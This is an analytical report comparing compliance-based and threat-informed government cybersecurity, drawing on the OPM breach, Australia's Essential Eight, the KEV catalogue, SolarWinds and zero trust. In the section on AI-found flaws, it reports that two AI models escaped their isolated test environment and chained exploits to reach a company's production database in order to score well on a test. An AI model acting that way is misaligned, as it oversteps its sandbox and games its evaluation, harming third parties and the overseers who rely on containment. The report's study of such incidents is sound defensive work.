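OPM failed to comply. It was more than two years late with the control that mattered most, which its auditors had been requesting since 2012. They had also been asking for yearly tests of every system since 2008. The breach is therefore poor evidence that a good baseline can't stop a state, because OPM did not have the baseline in place.

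Full compliance might still not have been enough. The same adversary was breaking into contractors and had possibly been inside OPM since 2012. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can wait until the employee signs in with a card and then use the open session. Compliance would have made the theft slower and easier to detect. With working logs, OPM might have noticed it in weeks instead of months, which could have kept most of the files from being stolen.

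The audit also shows a weakness in the compliance model itself. Its summary has eleven points, and the lack of a smart-card sign-in requirement comes last, after untested contingency plans and expired agreements with contractors. The points may not have been ranked, but a director could not have learned from the summary which gap a foreign intelligence service would use first. Seven months later, after the breach, Esser told Congress that smart-card sign-in was among the most critical technical areas for OPM to improve.

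Threat-informed security did not do well at OPM either. In the spring of 2014, OPM and the emergency team were watching a live adversary and knew what it was after, but they missed the second intruder, partly because the agency had incomplete logs and no full list of its servers. Complete logs and a server inventory were ordinary baseline requirements that both auditors and the people hunting the intruder needed.

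### What the 2014 law changed

Congress passed the Federal Information Security Modernization Act while the intruder was still undetected in OPM's network. It became law on 18 December 2014, the same month the intruder stole the personnel records. The act replaced most of the 2002 act but kept its core duties.

The new act made the Department of Homeland Security responsible for overseeing how civilian agencies carry out security policy, which OMB continued to set. The department can issue binding operational directives, which order agencies to take specific steps against a known threat or weakness. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now writes these directives. One of them, discussed in the section on Australia's Essential Eight, covers flaws that intruders are already exploiting.

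Agencies must also tell Congress about major incidents. OPM did so twice soon after the law took effect. It labeled the theft of personnel records a major incident on 23 April 2015 and notified Congress a week later. It labeled the theft of background files a major incident on 20 May and notified Congress on 27 May. The public learned of the first theft on 4 June and the second on 9 July.

The law encourages the use of automated tools to monitor systems continuously, according to GAO's testimony to the House, *Preliminary Results Show that Agencies' Implementation of FISMA Requirements Was Inconsistent* (Franks, 2022). OMB had already let agencies with a mature monitoring programme authorize systems on an ongoing basis instead of every three years. OPM had no such programme, so its auditors still held it to the three-year cycle.

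Homeland Security offers agencies a shared programme for this, Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM). Its tools list the devices on a network and check them for flaws and unsafe settings, and the results feed dashboards for the agency and the department. CDM is similar to the State Department's iPost, but on a much larger scale. It came too late for OPM, which by November 2014 had only sent in its requirements and met vendors. GAO reviewed the programme in 2020 and found shortcomings in how the department and selected agencies had implemented it.

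### Five levels and one verdict

Inspectors general now judge whether their agency's programme is effective, using a five-level scale: ad hoc (level 1), defined (2), consistently implemented (3), managed and measurable (4), and optimized (5). For multi-factor sign-in, an agency at level 2 has a written policy, one at level 3 applies it throughout, and one at level 4 also collects data on how well it works and acts on the results. The guidance normally treats level 4 as effective.

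Inspectors general apply the scale to the functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an otherwise voluntary guide that federal agencies have had to use since 2017. The original functions were identify, protect, detect, respond and recover, and NIST has since added govern. Each inspector general then gives an overall rating of effective or not effective, and may consider the agency's mission and resources.

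Inspectors general rated the information security programs of only 7 of 23 large civilian agencies effective in fiscal 2020, according to GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance* (2022), and the share had stayed between 22% and 30% since 2017. In fiscal 2022, the latest year covered by GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024), the number was 8 of 23.

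Officials at all 24 major agencies, including the Defense Department, nevertheless told GAO that the law had improved their security programmes, fourteen to a great extent and ten to a moderate extent. These officials run the programmes, so their opinion is not independent, but they also have to fill in the forms and so had reason to complain.

GAO objected in 2022 that OMB's guidance was unclear and that inspectors general therefore applied it in different ways. It also thought a rating with only two outcomes was too crude, since it groups an agency that barely misses the standard with one that has hardly any programme. OMB rejected both of GAO's recommendations, saying it wanted inspectors general to have flexibility.

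Two years later, GAO asked the agencies about the measures, which include hundreds of items a year. Half of the 24 chief information officers' offices said the measures did not always accurately reflect their agencies' security. Fifteen of the offices and nine inspectors general wanted more attention to risk and less to compliance.

One agency gave a hypothetical example in which nine of its ten systems are single servers that encrypt their stored data, and the tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data and encrypt nothing. OMB asks how many systems use encryption, so the agency reports 90%, although only 9 of its 100,009 machines, or about 0.009%, use it.

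The government-wide figures for fiscal 2022 have the same limitation, but they give some idea of where agencies put their effort. About 95% of the 23 civilian agencies' 6,218 systems had an authorization to operate, and 85% used multi-factor sign-in, a great improvement on OPM in 2014. Only 318 systems, or 5%, had been through a red-team exercise, and ten of the agencies had no red team. OMB now asks about red teams, but 15 of the chief information officers' offices complained that it had set no target for such tests.

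OMB told GAO that it could not change all the measures from one year to the next without losing the ability to track progress. This is a fair objection to constant revision, but a weaker defence of a count that gives one server the same weight as 100,000 devices.

### Orders without penalties

Binding directives were supposed to be harder to ignore than OMB's guidance. In December 2024 CISA issued one that required agencies to apply a list of settings to cloud services, such as e-mail and shared documents, by June 2025. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in September 2026 that 88 of 102 civilian agencies had missed the deadline. In February 2026, 78 agencies, or 76% of the 102, still had not complied (Starks, 2026, *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*).

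An agency counts as non-compliant if it misses a single mandatory setting, so the 76% figure overstates how many are badly exposed. But the missing settings included requiring multi-factor sign-in and blocking outdated sign-in methods, more than a decade after the intruder used KeyPoint's credentials. The inspector general blamed the law, which makes directives compulsory but gives CISA no power to enforce them. OMB had much the same problem under the 2002 act.

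The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds the tax records of most American adults. In September 2026 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration rated the agency's cybersecurity programme "not effective" for fiscal 2026. *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still 'not effective,' watchdog says* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the IRS passed on the govern, respond and recover functions but fell short on identify, protect and detect. Six of the seven systems the auditors sampled had critical flaws that the IRS had not fixed within the required 30 days. The IRS also did not give the auditors an inventory of its critical software, and a reorganisation had stalled its plan for continuous monitoring.

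The IRS disputed the rating of its monitoring and said it would keep improving. The agency's strengths would help most after an obvious attack, such as ransomware. An intelligence service copying tax records would try to stay unnoticed, as the intruder at OPM did for eleven months, and even a good response plan doesn't help until someone detects the theft.

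## Australia's Essential Eight and the case for a common baseline

Few US agencies finished implementing their baseline, so their failures can't show how much a good baseline would achieve. Australia offers a stronger case for baselines because an intelligence agency wrote its list of security recommendations. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), formerly the Defence Signals Directorate, intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's networks. It ranked its recommendations and based them on intrusions it had handled.

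### Four measures and 85% of intrusions

The agency's staff responded to serious incidents, looked for weaknesses in government systems and ran penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break in. They published their first list in February 2010 and revised it in the Defence Signals Directorate's *Top 35 Mitigation Strategies* (2012) after analysing newer incidents.

The first four measures were application whitelisting, patching applications (such as browsers and PDF readers), patching operating systems, and giving administrator rights to as few people as possible. Application whitelisting lets a computer run only the programs that the organisation has approved.

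The four controls back each other up. Suppose an emailed PDF exploits a flaw in the reader and installs a back door. If the reader has the latest patch, the exploit probably fails. If no patch exists yet, whitelisting can still stop the back door because nobody approved it. If the back door does run, it has only an ordinary user's rights, so the intruder has a harder time taking over other machines. Whitelisting might have stopped the 2009 attacks on Lockheed Martin even if the defenders had never seen that intruder.

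The Defence Signals Directorate's *Top 4 Mitigation Strategies for ICT* (2012) claimed that at least 85% of the intrusions the agency responded to in 2011 involved unsophisticated techniques that the four strategies would have mitigated. In 2013 the government made the four mandatory for its departments and most of its agencies.

The agency's Cyber Security Operations Centre argued that organisations should defend against crude attacks first, because these succeed wherever security is poor and cleaning up after them uses up scarce money and staff. On this argument, even an organisation that worries mainly about foreign spies should put the baseline in place first, so that its staff can look for spies instead of reinstalling infected computers.

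A common list also makes sense because a department that discovers one serious intrusion every few years can't work out from its own experience which protections matter most. An agency that responds to intrusions across a whole government has a much better chance of doing so.

### Maturity levels based on attackers

In 2017 ASD expanded the four measures to the Essential Eight by adding limits on Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), safer settings for browsers and similar software, regular backups, and multi-factor sign-in, which was the control that OPM most needed. According to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*, the new list also covered threats beyond targeted intrusions. Backups, for example, help an organisation recover from ransomware but are no help once a spy has copied its files.

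The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2025) grades each of the eight strategies from zero to three and defines these levels by the attackers an organisation should be able to withstand. Level Two assumes attackers with "a modest step-up in capability" from Level One. They spend more time on a target and use well-known methods to bypass its controls, such as phishing for passwords or tricking people to defeat weak multi-factor sign-in.

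The requirements rise with each maturity level. According to Open Security Architecture's *ASD Essential Eight Maturity Model*, whitelisting, which ASD now calls application control, blocks unapproved programs on workstations at Level One. Level Two covers all user-facing systems and logs the blocked attempts, and Level Three adds Microsoft's recommended block rules, which cover legitimate programs that intruders can misuse.

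The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) bases its levels on how capable the attacker is, whereas NIST bases its impact levels on how much harm a breach would do. ASD also changes its requirements in response to evidence about attackers. In November 2023, after assessing how quickly attackers exploited new flaws, it told organisations at all three levels to patch or otherwise mitigate critical flaws within 48 hours (ASD, 2023). The Essential Eight is therefore a baseline built from threat evidence, although organisations still mostly show compliance by checking for required conditions. The government requires all its departments to meet Level Two, whether or not a foreign intelligence service is targeting them.

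The Australian Signals Directorate considers the eight measures so effective against targeted intrusions and ransomware that every organisation should have them, but its *Strategies to Mitigate Cyber Security Incidents* warns that no set of strategies "is guaranteed to prevent all cyber security incidents". The government requires Level Two, which explicitly addresses attackers who use well-known methods, while a top intelligence service also has other methods.

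When ASD updated the levels, an agency could appear to get worse without changing anything, as iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* explains. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* reports that ASD found 25% of federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. ASD blamed the drop since 2023 on the stricter Level Two requirements it had introduced in November 2023.

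On 15 October 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) launched a successor to the Essential Eight, the ASD Essentials, with separate chapters for office networks, industrial equipment and cloud services. According to iTnews, organisations will report on each area separately instead of moving up a single scale of maturity levels. In its *ASD Essentials* announcement, ASD tells them to keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators change the rules. ASD calls the new framework "threat-informed", which fairly describes how it chooses the measures.

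### What departments claimed and what auditors found

The 85% figure assumes that organisations implement the measures, and many Australian federal agencies did not. The Australian National Audit Office repeatedly found low compliance with the mandatory four. InnovationAus' *Govt fails to meet own cyber standards* reports that only 24% of the entities in the office's performance audits since 2014 complied.

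Departments assessed themselves, and some overstated what they had implemented. The Attorney-General's Department, which was responsible for the government's protective security policy, said it had fully implemented two of the four measures, but an audit published in 2021 found that it had fully implemented only one. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet claimed all four, but the auditors found three. Crikey quotes the auditors' warning that weaknesses in that department's checks could help an intruder gain privileged access and then bypass other protections.

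The auditors also reviewed 18 agencies' self-assessments. Five said they had reached the required level, but only one had appropriate evidence for it, according to iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year*. The other four may not have meant to mislead anyone. An earlier audit, the Australian National Audit Office's *Cyber Resilience*, found that two of three organisations had assessed themselves accurately, and the auditors warned that shortcomings in the maturity model could lead organisations to overstate their compliance by accident.

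Independent checks still reveal gaps. The department that runs the Australian Parliament's network had a high-profile cyber security incident in 2019, and a 2026 audit found that it had implemented seven of the eight strategies below the required standard (IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight*). Its network serves 4,817 users, including members of parliament and their staff.

These audits show that a short, clear list of measures can go unimplemented even when it has the backing of an intelligence agency and a legal mandate. They give no reason to think that the eight measures are the wrong ones.

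### Do state intruders need anything better?

Some of the best evidence that intelligence services don't rely mainly on zero-days, or secret software flaws, comes from Rob Joyce. In January 2016, while he headed Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), he gave a public talk listed as *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*. He said that zero-days were less common in state operations than people thought, and that on big corporate networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without them. He considered stealing passwords and other credentials more productive. If intelligence services did rely mainly on zero-days, most of the Essential Eight would matter little against them.

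Joyce had an interest in playing down zero-days, because critics were accusing the NSA of keeping flaws secret instead of reporting them to software makers. One of those critics, the security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted the talk with some scepticism in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*. But later evidence about another country's hackers supports Joyce.

On 27 August 2025 the United States and about a dozen other countries issued a joint advisory about Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom security companies call Salt Typhoon. The campaign had been running since 2021, according to *Salt Typhoon operation*, a notice from Singapore's telecommunications regulator, IMDA. The hackers broke into the large routers of telephone and internet companies, and into government, transport, hotel and military networks. They often modified routers to keep their access. Chinese intelligence could use the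 stolen data to identify people's communications and track their movements around the world. An FBI official said the hackers had targeted over 600 companies in more than 80 countries, according to Decipher's *US Gov Links Private Chinese Firms to Salt Typhoon Hacks* (2025).

One of the largest known espionage campaigns of the decade relied, as far as anyone could tell, on weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. NCSC New Zealand's *China state-sponsored actors target networks globally* reports that the intruders had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and that investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Some of the flaws were years old.

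A baseline must cover the right machines, though. The State Department's iPost, for example, left out routers. Even if a baseline covers routers, patching one in 2025 would not have removed an intruder who had modified it in 2022.

### The list of flaws already in use

If states use known flaws, defenders should first fix the ones that attackers are exploiting. In November 2021 CISA started the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and issued a binding directive, BOD 22-01, ordering federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue by a deadline.

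CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only if it has a public identification number, there is credible evidence that someone has exploited it, and a patch or other remedy exists. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley explain in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* that most flaws are never exploited. When the catalogue passed 1,000 entries, CISA knew of about 250,000 flaws, so the list held roughly 0.4% of them. The catalogue combines the two models of security because analysts choose the entries by watching adversaries, and agencies then have to comply.

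CISA reported that the share of listed flaws that stayed open on federal systems for 45 days or more fell by 72%. The share fell by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scanning but were not bound by the directive. The two groups differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that the directive helped, even though it carried no penalty for missed deadlines, as SecurityWeek notes. Goldstein also told Congress that the federal attack surface from listed flaws on internet-facing systems shrank by 79% between fiscal 2022 and 2023, even as the list grew (The Record's *CISA*).

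The security company Bitsight also found faster patching in an outside measurement, though its results were less favourable. Organisations in general fixed flaws on the KEV list 3.5 times as fast as other flaws, but the median time to fix a listed flaw was still 174 days (The Record's *KEV list vulnerabilities patched significantly faster*), which gives a patient intruder time to do a great deal.

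All these figures measure patching, not intrusions, so we can't use them to work out how many intrusions the directive prevented. Like ATT&CK, the catalogue covers only what someone has detected, and Goldstein and his co-authors admit that some sophisticated adversaries leave "barely a trace".

### When a blocked attacker tries again

The 85% claim has the same weakness, because ASD could count only the intrusions it knew about. Suppose a government suffers 60 crude intrusions and 40 skilled ones in a year, and its defenders discover 54 of the crude ones and 8 of the skilled ones. If the four measures stop every crude intrusion and no skilled one, the defenders will calculate that the measures would have stopped 54 of 62 intrusions, or 87%, when the true figure is 60 of 100, or 60%.

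ASD has also described the 85% in different ways. In 2012 it was a share of intrusions. When the government made the four measures mandatory, ASD's *'Top 4' strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* described it as a share of intrusion techniques. The later claim is much weaker about any one attacker, because an intruder who knows 20 techniques, 17 of which the baseline blocks, can still use the other three.

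And a state intruder whose first attempt fails doesn't have to stop. Joyce's remark about persistence supports the baseline, since it means that states often use ordinary methods, but it is also a warning about what a baseline can do alone. Suppose each attempt has a 15% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

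1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

With unlimited attempts it approaches 100%. A baseline that blocks 85% of attempts thus only delays this intruder, unless somebody notices the failures.

Now suppose that each blocked attempt has some chance of exposing the intruder and ending the campaign. Call the chance of success per attempt *p* and the chance that a blocked attempt ends the campaign *d*. The intruder either succeeds at once, or fails unnoticed and is back where the campaign began, so the chance of eventual success, *P*, satisfies *P* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*P*. Rearranging gives

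*P* = *p* ÷ [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)]

When *p* is 15%, an intruder with unlimited attempts eventually succeeds 64% of the time if *d* is 10%, and 26% of the time if *d* is 50%. The table also shows a weaker and a stronger baseline.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | No detection | 10% of blocked attempts end the campaign | 50% of blocked attempts end the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (weak baseline) | 100% | 94% | 75% |
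| 15% | 100% | 64% | 26% |
| 5% (strong baseline) | 100% | 34% | 10% |

The best argument for a baseline, even against an intelligence service, is that baseline controls and detection make each other more effective. If the baseline is weak, detection does little because the intruder usually gets in before making a mistake that anyone could notice. Even a strong baseline eventually fails against an intruder who keeps trying, unless the organisation can also detect the attempts.

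Real attempts are not independent. If a company has no unpatched routers, the hundredth attack on its routers will fail like the first, but an intruder also learns from each failure. Ending a campaign is also harder than the model assumes. Lockheed's intruder came back with a new exploit less than three weeks after the first emails. On the other hand, the model leaves out the chance defenders have to catch an intruder who has already got in.

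The Essential Eight includes little detection beyond some logging at the higher levels. ASD's longer list of strategies has a separate detection section that covers continuous monitoring and response, hunting for intruders and capturing network traffic. An organisation that treats the eight as a complete programme misses these measures, which make it harder for intruders to stay in a network.

### Patching when AI finds the flaws

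Joyce's observation in 2016 partly reflected how hard zero-days were to find. The work took rare experts a long time, so it made sense to use zero-days sparingly. In 2026 AI made finding them much easier. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) describes two examples. In April the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when told to. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from their isolated environment during an internal test by using a previously unknown flaw. They then chained together further flaws to reach the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models did this to get a good score on the test, without having been told to attack anything.

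Patching deadlines based on the assumption that attackers need weeks to exploit a flaw now look too long. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* cites a Google report that puts the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, so exploitation begins, on average, a week before the patch is released. An organisation that installs the patch three days after its release is ten days behind the first attackers. Patching quickly is still worthwhile because the organisation may be ahead of the many other attackers who study the patch to learn how to exploit the flaw.

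Organisations are also falling behind on the flaws they already know about. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Teams were no less diligent, but they had more to fix. Sistany cites data from the security company Qualys showing that the number of instances to fix grew by 78%, while the median time to close those that teams closed stayed at nine days.

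In June 2026 CISA replaced its 2021 directive with BOD 26-04, which tells agencies to hurry with a few flaws and wait with most. It sorts them by four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the affected machine?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give total control?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. Some minor flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP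 (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, requires its providers to adopt matching rules by the same date.

For the most urgent flaws, the directive also requires agencies to check whether an intruder has already used them. Under CISA's guidance, summarised in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, staff save the contents of the machine's memory before patching, because switching the machine off would destroy them. Over the next two days, they look for back doors, movement to other machines and signs of theft. This rule is better than a deadline alone because the search might find a back door like the one at OPM.

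Sistany thinks CISA is right to prioritise but sees a weakness in its method. Three of CISA's four questions are really about how likely an outsider is to find and use the flaw. A deep design flaw in an internal system therefore gets the lowest priority, even though it may be very useful to an intruder who is already inside. Because the criteria are public, attackers can also work out where agencies will be slowest to act.

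Defenders have the same AI tools. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted in April that the models find flaws that already exist, so software makers can use the models to fix their products before attackers strike. It still recommended the Essential Eight. That seems right, because AI also lets attackers try every known flaw against far more targets, and several of the eight measures work even when defenders don't know about the flaw. Application control can block an unapproved program however it arrived, and restricted administrator rights limit what the program can do if it runs.

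But cheap zero-days worsen the defenders' odds. Suppose they raise the chance that an attempt gets past the baseline from 15% to 30%. If half of all blocked attempts end the campaign, the intruder's chance of eventual success rises from 26% to 46%. Even if every blocked attempt ended the campaign, the chance would still be 30%, because the first attempt might work. To reduce it below 30%, defenders have to find the intruder after the break-in.

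## SolarWinds, assumed breach and zero trust

Security engineers were designing for an intruder who is already inside well before AI made zero-days easy to find. Google had a strong reason to start after its staff detected an attack in mid-December 2009, the same one that later had the State Department rushing to patch Internet Explorer. In *A new approach to China* (2010), Google announced that the intruders had stolen intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large companies. They apparently also wanted the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but they got into only two and saw account details and subject lines, not the contents of messages.

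### Three early versions of the idea

Most company networks at the time relied on a perimeter. A firewall kept strangers out, and a computer could reach most internal services simply because it was inside. As Ward (2014) explained in *BeyondCorp*, an attacker who gets past such a perimeter has fairly easy access to everything behind it. Google decided to eliminate the privileged internal network in a project called BeyondCorp.

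It is unclear how much the attack influenced Google's decision to build BeyondCorp. BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a website that promotes the design, traces the project directly to the intrusion. Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams (2019), in *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, give more mundane reasons. By 2011, many of Google's employees worked from homes, hotels and cafes and found it a nuisance to connect through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel into the office network. Contractors worked inside the offices but needed only a few services, and people regularly carried infected laptops past the firewall. The convenience probably helped the project survive the several years it took to get the basics working.

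The US National Security Agency reached a similar view of its own networks. On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who led the NSA's defensive directorate, told a forum in Washington that "we have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as eWeek reported. According to Fox News, the NSA applied this assumption even to the most sensitive national security networks it protected. WikiLeaks had just begun to publish some 250,000 US diplomatic cables, which an army analyst with a valid account had copied. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* lists the agency's response as standardisation, constant auditing and sensors, the first two of which would also fit a compliance programme.

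Microsoft practices assumed breach by treating its networks, applications, services and user identities as if intruders already controlled them. A full-time red team attacks the live systems behind its cloud services, but not customers' data, without warning the engineers who run those systems. The defenders don't know which alarms are drills, so they have to respond to every alarm. Afterwards, the two teams review the whole attack together. An automated tool also repeats known attacks regularly to check that the alarms still work.

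Walton, a Microsoft manager quoted in iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, said that his group had been spending most of its money on preventing breaches and had to learn how to respond to one. The group's live tests aimed to reduce how long it took to detect an intruder and recover. In 2014 Microsoft told customers that this work went "above and beyond compliance accreditations". That was a sales pitch, but an accreditation doesn't show how long a company would take to detect an intruder.

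### A genuine signature on a poisoned update

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage the devices on a network. Orion has to connect to nearly all of those devices, and it often holds administrators' credentials. Many US federal agencies used it.

Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service was inside SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to the company's chief executive, whom GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) cites. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that the intruders then added test code to Orion as a dry run and, from February 2020, added a back door to a file that SolarWinds later sent to customers in ordinary updates.

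A software maker signs its updates with a digital certificate so that customers can check where they came from and that nobody has altered them since. The intruders added their code before SolarWinds signed the update, so the signature was genuine.

SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the update. The intruders went further into the networks of nine federal agencies, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022), and about 100 companies, according to the White House. That is fewer than 1% of the networks they could have entered. This restraint makes sense for an intelligence service, since each additional break-in increases the chance of detection.

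### Why the usual defences missed it

Application control, one of Australia's original four measures, was little help. These organisations had approved Orion, and a rule that trusts the maker's signature would have let the update through. Prompt patching made things worse, because customers who installed the update on the day it came out got the back door that those who hadn't updated Orion for a year avoided. Patching is still the right policy, because attackers exploit flaws much more often than they poison updates, but it depends on the supplier being secure.

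Detection based on known attacks did no better. The Department of Homeland Security runs EINSTEIN, a system that compares federal agencies' traffic with the addresses and patterns of known attacks. Matt Hartman, a CISA official, admitted in Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* that EINSTEIN did not prevent the intrusion and did not detect it until private companies supplied the details. The back door was new, and it disguised its messages as the reports Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

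EINSTEIN was useful afterwards. CISA searched EINSTEIN's stored traffic records for the newly identified addresses and found suspicious connections from a handful of agencies, which helped it identify more victims. Hartman thought that without EINSTEIN some departments might still not know they had been breached. Suzanne Spaulding, who used to run CISA's predecessor, said that the system had also missed the OPM breach but then helped protect other agencies from a repeat. But this does little to hinder an intelligence service that builds a new tool for each important operation.

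Security Magazine reported that CISA had acknowledged basic measures such as firewall rules could have reduced the damage. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in June 2021 that it had seen victims whose firewalls blocked the Orion server's outgoing connections, and that the intruders got no further there. A server that manages the internal network seldom needs to contact unfamiliar machines on the internet, so administrators could block such connections without knowing about the back door. They would first need to work out which connections each server needs, however, and many organisations had never done so.

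### Two phones

FireEye, which investigates breaches for its clients, found intruders in its own network in November 2020. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, described the discovery in a February 2021 interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*. Security staff reviewing an employee's sign-in noticed two phones registered for two-factor authentication. They called the employee, who denied registering the second phone.

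The investigators traced the intrusion to FireEye's Orion server, reverse-engineered the software, found the back door and told SolarWinds. By then the intruders had stolen the tools that FireEye's red teams used to test clients' networks.

The first clue was a small oddity in an account, which no list of known malware or bad addresses would have contained. The intruders exposed themselves by trying to get around FireEye's multi-factor sign-in, a baseline control. This supports the earlier argument that a baseline and detection strengthen each other. But somebody had to look at the record and make a phone call, and FireEye has far more people trained to do that than most agencies. Agencies with the same back door had missed it for months. According to GAO, some had also kept too little data for investigators to collect good evidence.

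In some networks, the intruders went on to attack the sign-in system. Many organisations have a server where employees sign in once and receive a token, a signed digital statement that identifies the employee and confirms they passed the required checks. Cloud services accept this token in place of a password. CISA's alerts at the time described how intruders with administrator rights copied the secret key used to sign tokens. They could then forge a token for any employee. The cloud service found the signature valid and opened the employee's mailbox. Multi-factor authentication did not stop them because the forged token let them skip the sign-in where it is checked.

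### Following one request

Zero trust applies the assume-breach idea to access. Each request has to pass its own checks, whichever network it comes from. Google's version is among the best documented, and *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes its parts in detail.

Suppose an accountant in a hotel tries to open the company's billing system on a laptop. The request reaches a gateway, a server that checks requests before allowing access to the system. A request from the accountant's desk at headquarters would go through the same checks.

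The accountant signs in, with a second factor if the policy requires one. The laptop presents a certificate that ties it to a record in the company's device inventory. The certificate alone does not grant access. If a thief copies it to another machine, the system detects that two machines have the same certificate but different hardware details and lowers their level of trust.

The laptop already has a trust tier when the request arrives. A program keeps recalculating the tier from dozens of facts, such as whether the disk is encrypted, whether the management software is running and whether the latest patches are installed. A laptop that has missed some minor patches may drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications. One that lacks a critical patch may be limited to the services that can repair it, and a stolen one has no access at all.

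A central policy engine then compares the laptop's tier with the minimum for the billing system, checks what the accountant's role allows, and allows or refuses the request. It can also use live information, such as whether the request comes from an address range known for attacks. Google requires authorisation for every request, including later ones. If the laptop's anti-virus software reports an infection, the laptop's new tier usually reaches the gateways in less than a second.

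The intruder at OPM, who had a contractor's user name and password, would have failed the device check. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop would reach only that employee's applications instead of the whole network. But if the laptop looks healthy and the employee has signed in, the intruder can use the employee's access and pass every check, because the checks don't measure intent.

An Orion server would also look healthy, since it was patched, registered and running approved software. Zero trust would have helped only if the agency had limited what the server could reach, inside and outside the network. The firewall rule that CISA described set some of those limits without any new architecture.

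The system depends on its inventory, which at Google drew on more than 15 sources and took in about three million changes a day. A typing error in a serial number, or a motherboard moved from one computer to another during a repair, could lock an employee out. Google's engineers also found that some services supposedly shut down were still running. Services that could not meet the new rules got exceptions, each with a named owner and an expiry date that software enforced. Federal agencies had for years accepted known weaknesses in writing without comparable controls.

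### The order and the memorandum

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, five months after the discovery of the SolarWinds breach. It gave agencies 60 days to write a plan for zero trust and 180 days, until 8 November 2021, to adopt multi-factor authentication and encrypt their data in storage and in transit. An agency that could not finish in time had to explain why in writing. The order also called for better logs, tools to detect intruders on individual machines, and guidelines for secure development by software suppliers. GAO thought the order could help with the poor evidence collection after SolarWinds if agencies carried it out well.

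OMB turned the plan into specific goals in memorandum M-22-09, dated 26 January 2022. Agencies had 60 days to submit an implementation plan and until 30 September 2024, the end of the fiscal year, to meet the goals.

| Area | Main goals in M-22-09 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Centrally managed staff accounts; multi-factor sign-in that a fake website can't capture and reuse |
| Devices | A complete inventory, and the ability to detect and respond to attacks on each device |
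| Networks | Encrypted web traffic and address look-ups; a plan to split the network into isolated parts |
| Applications | Treat every application as if it were open to the internet; test it rigorously; accept reports of flaws from outsiders |
| Data | Categorise sensitive data, watch who uses it and keep logs |

The memorandum also required agencies to consider at least one fact about the device, along with the user's identity, when granting access. Within a year, each agency had to make at least one moderate-impact system that had been closed to the internet safe to use over the internet without a VPN. A written policy can't satisfy that requirement, because people have to be able to use the system.

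Agencies also had to stop making staff change their passwords regularly, because people respond by choosing weaker ones. Requiring regular changes would have broken the rules in 2023, but in 2010 the State Department's iPost penalized offices one point a day for every user password older than 60 days.

### Twenty plans and five agencies

In an early survey reported by Security Magazine, 63% of federal respondents expected to meet the requirements on time. When asked about obstacles, 58% named the need to rebuild or replace old systems, and 48% thought their agency lacked enough expert staff.

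GAO's *Cybersecurity* (GAO-27-108661), published on 18 November 2026, reviewed progress at 22 large civilian agencies. As of August 2026, almost two years after the deadline, only five had addressed all the OMB and NIST guidance GAO examined. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, identifies them as the Departments of Transportation, Labor and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

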